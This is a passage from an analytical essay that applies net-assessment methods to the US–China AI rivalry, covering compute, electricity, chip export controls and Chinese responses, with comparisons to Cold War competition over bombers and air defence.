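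The table compares the two countries' main resources. Its figures for company investment and downloads of open models come from *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's April 2026 testimony to a House committee.

| Resource | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% of world total | About 10% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
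| AI compute, by owner | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% (all companies) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of all kinds | 46% | 21% | September 2026 | Li |
| Installed data centre capacity | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | May 2026 | JPMorganChase |
| Average yearly growth in power capacity since 2010 | About 1 GW | About 50 GW | May 2025 | Kalra and colleagues |
| Investment by one large company | Microsoft: about $80bn in 2025 | Alibaba: over $53bn over three years | April 2026 | Chan |
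| AI revenue of leading companies | OpenAI and Anthropic: 100 (index) | Six companies: about 10 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Education and talent score, out of 100 | 60 | 58 | 2025 | Li and Yin |
| Downloads of open models on Hugging Face | Fewer | More | April 2026 | Chan |

**Chips.** The American lead in compute is likely to last for years, because China cannot yet make enough advanced chips. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's total output will amount to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Without access to foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier,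 2026).

Chinese compute is hard to estimate because some of the chips arrive illegally. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Both countries' semiconductor supplies are vulnerable to disruption, but Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5 per cent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. Losing even that small share could stop production if it includes something chipmakers cannot quickly buy elsewhere.

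**Capital.** Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba's plan works out at about $18 billion a year. Chinese state funding includes a new $138 billion venture capital fund that has AI in robots and other machines as a key target. But R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, suspects that a few American technology companies have more free cash than Beijing could direct to AI. He offered this as a guess in the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026) and invited others to check the sums.

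This advantage is easy to use but could disappear quickly. The spending depends on a few companies and on investors who expect large profits. JPMorganChase notes that the productivity gains meant to justify it have not yet appeared in the wider economy. Investors could lose patience within months, whereas China would need years to build an equivalent to ASML.

**Talent.** The figures for talent are nearly equal, but they are among the least informative. Chan says that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at leading conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022. That figure is old for a field that changes so quickly, and some of those researchers may work in the United States. Edelman would bet on the United States to lead in innovation, partly because it attracts researchers from all over the world, but he adds that it could squander this advantage. Immigration policy could therefore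 change the balance of talent faster than either country's universities.

**Open and closed models.** Most leading American models are closed, and customers pay to use them over the internet. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Edelman says some American firms are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones. Chan says Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

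The American approach is clearly winning if the objective is revenue, but China is doing better at getting developers around the world to build on its technology. American infrastructure even helps China do this, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

It is less clear how much power these downloads give Beijing. European officials worry that Washington could cut off their access to American models, a concern Edelman heard repeatedly at the Munich Security Conference. Beijing cannot cut off a company that already has Qwen on its own computers. Releasing a model openly gets it to more people but leaves its owner with less control. Beijing's influence would have to come from users' dependence on future versions, or from the technical standards that spread with the models.

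**Factories and robots.** China is strongest in combining AI with manufacturing. Unitree, a Chinese company, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan argues that China benefits because its factories both supply the sensors, batteries and motors for robots and provide places to use them. The robots then collect data that help train better ones.

American companies are ahead in some of the software. Chan describes Waymo and Tesla as leaders in autonomous driving, and Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence as having some of the best models for controlling robots. Even Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects explosive growth in robotics only after breakthroughs in software and embodied intelligence (Zhou 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). If American companies make those breakthroughs, China may still be the country that can mass-produce robots,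 but it will need access to the software.

**Armed forces.** Kahl treats the adoption of AI by national security agencies and its adoption in the economy as separate races. Outsiders can learn little from published figures about who is winning the national security race, since neither government has much reason to reveal its progress or its problems. Buying AI is also different from using it well, so an assessor would want to know which units have the systems, how often they train with them and whether commanders trust the results.

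Cyber operations are the clearest case in which a short lead could have military value. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds software weaknesses that human experts and earlier systems had missed. Chan warns that it would be bad for the United States if China had such a model first and could try it on American defences. Chinese models trail by some months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at up to nine. A lead of that length matters little for drafting emails, but defenders could use it to find and repair many weaknesses. The repairs help only if the people who run power stations and hospitals install them in time.

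### What each country is competing for

Rivals can also have different goals. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task a human can. He said they want to use AI as a tool throughout manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. In the June podcast he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced of the importance of AI but not of AGI.

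American leaders describe their aims differently. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance", a passage quoted in a critical Lawfare article. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that widespread use, low cost and integration into physical systems will matter more.

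Kahl takes this further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He argues that the two countries are on different paths and that the competition is splitting into several, including frontier models, computing infrastructure, global standards and physical systems. Leading in one does not automatically help a country in the others. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" in which each country leads in different areas and neither wins outright.

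The main objection to Kahl's view is that one of these competitions might decide all the others. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage, but disputes key parts of it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats the pursuit of advanced AI as the real purpose of American chip controls. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could otherwise set the rules and use the best models for automated repression. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

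Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve once it does most of the research on its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes this process as central to the current debate over American technology controls. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and capability, on some scale, doubles every six months. The leader's models are then always twice as capable as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. A follower only six months behind could then be in a very weak position.

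A large gap in capability would still not guarantee a permanent advantage. The leader would need time to turn its models into weapons, medicines or economic growth, and the follower could copy some of the methods. Edelman also doubts that there will be a clear end point, and says one could argue that a form of AGI already exists.

A different difficulty with Chan's account is that China's goals are hard to separate from its means. A country with little advanced compute would concentrate on efficient models and practical uses whether or not it wanted AGI. Chan attributes the Chinese approach to both limited resources and official priorities. If China had as many chips as the United States, its goals might look more like American goals.

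Beijing's goals may also be shifting. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about AGI, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially in semiconductors. In the summer of 2026 China put into service its first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips. But the Chinese government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when it set a goal of becoming the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. And *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) measures the new cluster by how much everyday use it could support, between 5 and 10 per cent of China's demand, which fits Chan's account.

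On present evidence, Chan describes Chinese policy well, but his description is not a reliable forecast, because a government can change its goals much faster than it can build a chip industry. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was close and would be decisive, they could move chips and researchers from many projects to one. An assessor should watch where China puts its best chips as well as what its officials say.

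### Electricity, from difference to advantage

Electricity is a good asymmetry for illustrating the whole method, because the difference is enormous and its importance depends heavily on the objective. China added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and over four years it built as much as the entire American grid. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. China also builds transmission lines faster. According to Kalra and colleagues, it finished a 1,287-mile line in under three years, while the 732-mile TransWest Express in the United States took more than fifteen years to get from proposal to groundbreaking.

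These figures overstate the difference somewhat. About 80 per cent of the capacity China added in 2025 was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum, and China wastes some of this power because its grid cannot carry it all. If the new solar and wind plants produce a fifth of their maximum, they would supply about 86 GW on average. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 GW. So one year of Chinese solar and wind construction could supply more electricity than all American data centres are likely to need in 2030, though most of it will go to uses other than data centres.

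To see what this means for AI, it helps to separate chips from power. A country's usable compute is roughly

C = min(K, P/e),

where K is the computing power of its chips, P is the electricity available to run them, and e is the electricity needed per unit of computing. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

Suppose the United States has chips for 100 units of compute, each needing one unit of power, but only 80 units of power. It can use 80 units of compute. China has 60 units of power but chips for only 15 units of compute. Its chips are less efficient and need two units of power per unit of compute, so running all of them takes 30 units of power. Doubling its electricity would not let China use more compute. But if it had chips for 60 units of compute, it would need 120 units of power, and its ability to build power stations quickly would become very valuable.

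The real situation seems to resemble the first case. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle, and attributes this to a shortage of advanced servers. The United States has the opposite problem. Edelman says that American companies have announced many data centres but far fewer are on their way to completion, partly because of permits and slow grid connections.

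If the objective is to train the most capable model in the next year or two, electricity affects the size of the American lead more than who leads, because China has power to spare but too few chips. American companies can also pay for power from outside the grid, as SpaceX did by running its Colossus data centres largely on natural gas.

Electricity matters even less for spreading models abroad. Someone in Brazil or Kenya who downloads a Chinese model runs it on local electricity or in a data centre that may belong to an American company. Electricity also matters little for many military uses. A drone carries its own battery, and an army needs only a small share of a country's electricity to run models for planning or intelligence.

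China's advantage in electricity could be decisive if the goal is to run AI cheaply throughout an economy in the 2030s. Millions of AI agents and robots working all day would need a great deal of computing, and the cost of power would affect how many of them businesses could afford. ARI's *The Weakest Link* suggests that China may be better placed to expand its energy supply for AI, even though the United States currently has more data centre capacity. But China would first have to make far more chips. Its chipmakers hope to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, though, much of China's electricity advantage will be of little use for AI until at least 2028.

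That gives the United States a few years to build power stations and transmission lines, and Congress could speed up construction by making permits easier to get. China could make construction harder even without adding data centres of its own, because its manufacturers dominate the production of the transformers and switchgear that the United States needs to expand its grid.

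## Interaction: how each side's moves change the other's

An advantage is worth less if the rival can get around it. A net assessor therefore has to estimate how the rival will respond to each move and how long the response will take. According to Bracken, net assessment grew out of the need to connect American defence policy with opponents' likely reactions.

### Why net assessors study organisations

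Bracken writes that game theory has never been very useful in net assessment, because large governments do not choose their replies in the way it describes. Game theory usually treats each country as a single player that knows what it wants and picks the best reply to whatever it expects the other to do. In practice, a country's response is the combined result of separate decisions by departments with different budgets, routines and ambitions. In the Soviet Union, for example, some design bureaus got extra money because of their political influence. Bracken saw a similar process in 2006 in China, India, Iran and elsewhere, where civilian defence scientists were gaining influence at the expense of infantry generals. An analyst who treated each of these governments as a single player would have missed a change that was likely to affect their nuclear strategies.

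Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, made this kind of mistake about the Soviet Union. He believed that nuclear superiority was useless once each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, and he assumed that Soviet leaders had reached the same conclusion. In 1965 he said they had decided they had lost the numerical race and were no longer trying to compete. Balzer (2024) recounts in *Knowing Your Enemy* that McNamara held American forces at 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones and expected Moscow to show similar restraint. By 1975 the Soviet Union had 1,572 and 815, about 40 per cent more in total.

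McNamara explained the Soviet build-up as a reaction to the earlier American one. After the Cold War, Vitalii Kataev, a senior official, attributed it instead to "a kind of internal arms race" within the Soviet defence industry. Schlesinger, then at RAND, had already criticised McNamara's theory. He thought Soviet military organisations were slow and attached to outdated doctrines, so their values were a better guide to their behaviour than the logic of the situation. He and Marshall travelled to Harvard Business School to exchange ideas with management experts.

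A game theorist could fairly reply that McNamara gave the Soviet player the wrong goals and that a model with the right ones would have done better, but someone would still have had to study Soviet organisations to find those goals. Organisational explanations have a different weakness, which is that a bureaucracy has so many habits and factions that an analyst can find one to explain almost any response after the event. The explanation is more convincing if the analyst identifies the habit early and it then persists. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus did this when they concluded that the Soviet Union was disposed to invest heavily in air defence.

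### American bombers and Soviet air defences

The German invasion of 1941 and the air raids on Moscow left Soviet leaders with a lasting fear of attack from the air. From 1945 to the early 1960s they spent more on air defences than on strategic offensive forces, although missiles were making bombers less important. The Soviet Union also had a separate air defence service with a leading position in the military, and its commanders had a strong incentive to ask for more radars, fighters and missiles. In the 1960s the Soviet Union devoted 15 per cent of its military spending to air defence, while the United States was cutting its own air defences. McNamara called this "the greatest single military error in the world".

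Schlesinger wanted to encourage the error. As Secretary of Defense, he strongly supported the B-1, a bomber that could fly close to the ground. In December 1974 he told President Gerald Ford that the bomber would force Moscow to spend large sums on air defence, money that might otherwise go to more worrying programmes. He expected the same of cruise missiles, which could follow the terrain at low altitude.

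Low-flying aircraft are expensive to defend against because radar cannot detect objects far beyond the horizon. A radar 20 metres above flat ground can detect an aircraft flying at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, but an aircraft flying at 60 metres from only about 50 kilometres. To watch 10,000 kilometres of border, a defender would need about 12 such radars against high-flying bombers and about 100 against low-flying ones.

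In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Defense, turned this way of thinking into a formal programme, the Competitive Strategies Initiative. Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, describes its method as planning at least three steps ahead: a move, the opponent's response and a counter-response. Planners looked for lasting American strengths to set against lasting Soviet weaknesses. They assumed that every advantage was temporary and tried to predict how long the Soviet Union would take to react. They also aimed to get the opponent to put resources into less threatening forces, and Weinberger cited the ability of American bombers to penetrate Soviet airspace as an earlier success.

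American officials certainly intended to impose these costs, because Schlesinger wrote it down at the time. The evidence that they succeeded is weaker. According to Balzer, Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose by 8 per cent in the mid-1980s in response to the B-1, new cruise missiles and the Pershing II ballistic missile. If air defence still took 15 per cent of the military budget, this increase would have added only about 1.2 per cent to total military spending, though the Soviet economy had little to spare.

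Balzer also quotes a Soviet planner who said that his country's air defences were not designed to detect the new missiles, and that Moscow was already compromising when the United States had deployed barely a third of them. This supports the view that the missiles put pressure on Soviet diplomacy, but it is not evidence that they led the Soviet Union to waste money.

It is also hard to know how much of the spending the bombers caused. Soviet leaders spent heavily on air defence in the 1960s, even as McNamara held back American forces and cut development of a low-flying bomber. Balzer takes this as proof that American restraint did not reassure them. But if Soviet spending stayed high without American pressure, some of it would probably have continued in the 1980s without the B-1. A full account would also compare the Soviet cost with what the United States paid for its bombers.

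Marshall admitted that in the cases of such moves he knew of, "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis", because the benefits had seemed almost self-evident to the people involved. Balzer, who is sympathetic to the strategy, credits it with moving the competition into areas where the United States had an advantage. A safer conclusion is that American bombers helped to sustain an expensive Soviet habit and made it somewhat more expensive.

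### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

American chip controls are meant to deny China computing power, but they also affect what China spends money on. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States stopped Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Nvidia then designed slower chips that it could still sell there, and in October 2023 the United States extended the controls to more chips and more countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the United States also blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, so that foreign factories would need an American licence to make chips for them.

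Chinese companies responded by trying to protect their own supplies, partly by stockpiling chips when they expected tighter rules. American procedure sometimes gave them time to do so. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for many more countries, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted that exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. The Trump administration announced that month that it was dropping the rule, and nobody enforced it.

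Some companies bought smuggled chips, while others found ways to use chips outside China. One way was to buy them through a foreign subsidiary, although the United States had required a licence for such sales since November 2023. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the end of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had already obtained high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. Another way was to rent computing power from a foreign data centre.

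Chinese developers also reduced the amount of computing they needed, and Chan lists several of their techniques in his April 2026 testimony to Congress. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each piece of text, so a very large model needs much less computing to run. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and computing but can make the model worse if the developer takes it too far. American companies use these methods too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research because Chinese companies have fewer chips.

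Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them into one system, such as its CloudMatrix 384. These systems need more electricity than American ones to do the same work, but China has electricity to spare.

A developer can also save on research and training by distilling a stronger model, which means asking it many questions and training a weaker model on the answers. Anthropic has attributed large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. The campaigns use networks of accounts to hide who is asking, and American companies have begun to share information to stop them.

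Distillation weakens the link between chips and capability, because Chinese developers get some of the benefit of American compute without importing chips. A better American model also gives them better answers to copy. But Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese companies publish. Distillation alone therefore does not explain how these companies have stayed so close.

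Open-weight models let Chinese companies gain users abroad despite their shortage of chips, and this has started to change American policy. The White House's AI Action Plan identified the lack of strong American open models as a problem. Chan suggests that the government offer American companies financial or other incentives to develop them.

### Loosening, refusal and tightening in 2026

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously refused licences by default, but under the new policy they would consider each application individually. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out the conditions, which included requirements that the exporter certify that the United States had enough supply, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and guard against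 remote access. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Then Beijing limited the imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the legal chips Beijing was holding back were almost equivalent to the 660,000 H100s that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

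China has also restricted its own exports. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a company to obtain a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,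 where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, but it exempts sales to American companies there if the seller reports them.

The bureau was already preparing for the next response. It threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The bureau also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

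A day after the bureau filed the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related products to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, as saying that the committee could lead Nvidia to restrict itself. If it does, the controls will limit Nvidia more than their text requires.

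The US government appears to have been divided during these events, so they do not look like a contest between two single-minded players. The November rule came amid divisions within the Trump administration over chip sales, and in the same week as a planned visit by Trump to China (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). If, as this implies, the bureau did not write the November rule, its past behaviour would have been a poor guide to the rule.

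China's response also depends on many organisations. Williams (2025) points out in *Winning the Defining Contest* that local governments provided two-thirds of the country's science and technology funding in 2022. Cities compete to attract chip and robot companies. Moutai, which makes the liquor baijiu, has set up two funds to support semiconductors and biotechnology. Williams attributes the funds less to patriotism than to politics, since the province of Guizhou controls the company and gains from backing the priorities of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

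This kind of response is slow to organise and probably wastes a good deal of money on duplicate projects. It is also hard to reverse, because officials who have staked their careers on a local chip company will want to keep supporting it even if Washington lifts the controls. The main threat to their plans may be domestic, because local governments' income from property and taxes has been falling.

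### Do the controls widen the American lead?

The best evidence that the controls widen the lead is how little computing power China has been able to make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total output in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Chan identifies China's chip factories as the main bottleneck. They cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they have to print the finest circuits in several passes with older ones, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had some reason to complain, since he would have liked the bans lifted, but his account fits the production figures.

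Chan argues that the controls may speed up Chinese chip development in the medium and long term. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese-made chips had nearly 41 per cent, about half of that from Huawei. Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is testing a Chinese chipmaking machine that could replace some of its older foreign ones. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

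The market share is less impressive than it sounds, because a control that cuts foreign sales raises the domestic share even if domestic companies make no progress. Suppose a country buys 100 units of chips a year, 90 foreign and 10 domestic. A control then cuts foreign sales to 20, while domestic sales rise to 14. The domestic share has gone from 10 per cent to 41 per cent, but the country now gets 34 units instead of 100. The production plans are better evidence, although a count of chips does not show how powerful they are.

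The American controls did not cause all of the progress Chinese chipmakers have made since 2022. China announced plans in 2014 to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Chan says the controls "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear", which implies that the efforts had already begun.

Much of the argument also treats two export controls as one, though the United States could loosen one and tighten the other. A ban on selling finished chips to China creates customers for Huawei, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia need another supplier. A ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can supply. Critics who say the controls help Chinese chipmakers are therefore mostly talking about the ban on chips, while the evidence of low output mostly reflects the ban on tools.

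The H200 episode partly tested what loosening American export controls would do. Beijing restricted the chips, when it should have welcomed them if the controls were all that kept China's self-sufficiency programme going. The Soviet Union similarly kept funding air defences while McNamara was showing restraint. Beijing's response weakens the argument that selling China more chips would persuade it to abandon self-sufficiency, although one year of an uncertain licensing policy is limited evidence.

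The controls compare unfavourably with the bombers in one important respect. Extra Soviet radars were of little use except against American aircraft, so buying them left Moscow less money for something more dangerous. Chinese chip factories, however, produce what the United States is trying to deny China. Their high costs burden China, but if they succeed, China will have a chip industry that Washington can no longer restrict.

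On balance, the controls have probably widened the American lead in compute. Chan, who is sceptical of relying on them, agrees that they have slowed China in the near term. How long the effect lasts will depend mainly on how soon Chinese companies can make good chipmaking tools.

### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how both sides of the argument can be right. Suppose a control removes 100 units of chips a year from a country's supply. The country's chipmakers respond by producing 10 extra units in the first year, 30 in the second, 70 in the third and 120 in the fourth.

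| Year | Chips lost | Extra domestic output | Effect in the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | −70 | −160 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | −30 | −190 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | +20 | −170 |

Over the four years, the country loses 170 units of chips in total, but the control's effect changes sign, and in year four the country gets 20 more units than it would have without the control. Neither year one nor year four alone shows this change or the total loss. An analyst who looks only at year one will call the control a great success, and one who looks only at year four will say it has backfired. If the yearly gain stays at 20 units, the country will need another eight and a half years to make up the loss. If extra output keeps growing by 50 units a year, the country will make up the loss in year six.

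Whether the control was worthwhile depends on when chips matter most. If the crucial contest falls in the first three years, losing 190 units could decide it. If the contest lasts for decades, the stronger domestic industry matters more, especially since the chips lost in year one would soon have been obsolete.

The result is also very sensitive to the assumptions. If half of the extra output would have appeared without the control, because the government was already building up the industry, the control induces only 5, 15, 35 and 60 units, and the four-year total is −285. If instead the original response is unchanged and smugglers replace 30 of the lost units every year, the total is only −50. Anyone assessing the real controls would need to estimate both how much of the extra output would have appeared anyway and how much is smuggled, and neither is easy to observe.

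Time delays are central to the model of AI rivalry in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). In the model, a shortage leads to investment, but new capacity arrives only later, and the delay differs between inputs such as chips, electricity and water. The model is qualitative and does not forecast how long the delays will last for China.

### Perceptions of the balance

Governments respond to what they believe about the balance, and their beliefs are often out of date. Bracken cites the American journalist John Gunther, who wrote in *Inside Asia* in October 1941 that "as everyone knows, Britain is the strongest military power in Asia". Gunther had spent the summer interviewing leaders in Japan, Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere. His claim had been true for nearly a hundred years, but within a few months Japanese forces showed that it no longer was. Bracken ranks Britain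 a distant third at the time, behind the United States and Japan.

Gunther was mistaken because the leaders he interviewed shared an outdated view, and interviewing more of them would only have made him more confident in it. Practitioners of net assessment therefore study the forces and the perceptions of them separately, then compare the two.

DeepSeek's release of its model in January 2025 tested beliefs about AI, though less severely than a war would. Williams writes that narratives of American leadership in AI collapsed, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply. Many Americans had underestimated Chinese developers. But the reaction may have gone too far, since a strong model from one Chinese company did not give China more chips.

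In June 2024 Xi said publicly that China was weak in "original innovation capabilities", that foreigners controlled important technologies and that the country lacked top scientists. Williams adds that Xi has acknowledged China's failure to produce breakthroughs on the scale of large language models or mRNA vaccines. These remarks are evidence of what Xi believed, but he was also urging scientists to feel a "new sense of urgency", which gave him a reason to emphasise weakness.

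Chinese analysts distinguish between training new models and running finished ones (inference). Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who thinks the Nvidia chips already in China can support companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. He says Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle much of the inference. Training the next generation of leading models will be harder, because thousands or tens of thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months, and companies that switch to Chinese hardware have to adapt their software.

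Global Times is state-run and has an interest in making China look resilient, so Chen's confidence about inference deserves some caution. His admission about training is more credible because it does not help that message. It is also consistent with American estimates of chip production.

In the same article, Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, says the United States has always wanted to tighten its controls: "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses." American policy is probably less consistent than that, given the divisions in Washington. But a Chinese company that believes Huo will adapt its software to Huawei's chips even while Nvidia's are on sale, because it expects to lose access to the American chips. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November will have strengthened that belief, although Nvidia may have stopped partly because Beijing refused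 to let the chips in.

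## Long-term competition: trends, time horizons and scenarios

Chip controls and the Chinese responses to them are part of a rivalry that may last for decades. In 1972 Marshall argued that a country in such a rivalry should plan for the whole rivalry and choose the areas where it competes well. Net assessors therefore study trends over decades and scenarios set twenty to twenty-five years ahead. AI is hard to assess this way because the best model may be out of date within a year.

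### The 1972 framework

Marshall succeeded Schlesinger as RAND's director of strategic studies in 1968 and looked for a framework to guide its research. He published one in April 1972 as *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, written mainly for US Air Force planners. Andre traces the framework partly to Marshall's interest in work at Harvard Business School, where scholars were developing business strategy as a field.

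Marshall believed that the strategic arms competition would continue whatever the outcome of the arms control talks then under way. He thought the United States could influence the character of the competition, partly through agreements but more through the way it competed. In his view, the country should therefore identify the main features of the competition, settle its own goals and then develop a strategy.

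Planners had a roughly fixed budget for strategic forces in any given period, and the strategy had to fit it. If they spent freely on expensive protection against unlikely threats, they would have too little left for likely ones, or for moves that made Soviet problems worse. American planners had learned to spend this way when their country was far ahead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had larger strategic forces and seemed to be spending more on them, although Marshall admitted that spending was very hard to compare. He concluded that the United States was not competing effectively.

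In research, for example, the United States had tried to lead in every technology it considered important, and Marshall thought it could no longer afford to. He wanted to know how the cost of leading in a field compared with the cost of following, and in which fields the United States would benefit most from letting the Soviets lead. Andre describes the aim as achieving American goals at less cost than the Soviets would incur achieving theirs.

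In AI, a company that follows can copy methods that have already worked, distil stronger models, and avoid paying for many of the leader's failed experiments. A country can therefore sensibly follow in frontier models and spend the savings elsewhere, provided that being a few months late does not make it lose the whole contest.

The weakest part of the framework is its treatment of whether the competition was avoidable. Marshall believed it was not, and called for a test of that belief. But he also recommended preparing a case for the wider public that the competition was inevitable, which is odd to plan before the test is complete. If both governments treat a rivalry as unavoidable, their preparations can help to make it so. Marshall's partial reply was that the usual picture of the arms race, in which each side promptly matched the other, was false or doubtful. Almost all of the more serious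 classified studies described slower and more complicated interactions. McNamara's experience supports this, but it does not rule out that an agreement could have slowed the competition.

Shishko's *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (1979) divides researchers into a "business policy" school and a school that relied on a revised form of traditional economics. Marshall's framework belongs to the business policy school.

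### Trends, scenarios and games over decades

A trend shows whether a lead is growing, which a comparison from a single year cannot. Long trends are especially useful for assessing military forces because equipment lasts. If a navy keeps its ships for thirty years and replaces them at an even rate, two-thirds of today's fleet will still be in service in ten years. An analyst who knows the present fleet and the shipyards can therefore predict much about the future fleet.

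Studying long trends also reveals habits, such as the Soviet Union's steady spending on air defence. One of Marshall's first recommendations in 1972 was to write a history of the strategic competition since the Second World War. But a trend may not continue if its causes change. Extending the Soviet military trends of 1972 by twenty-five years would have produced a wrong forecast, because the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

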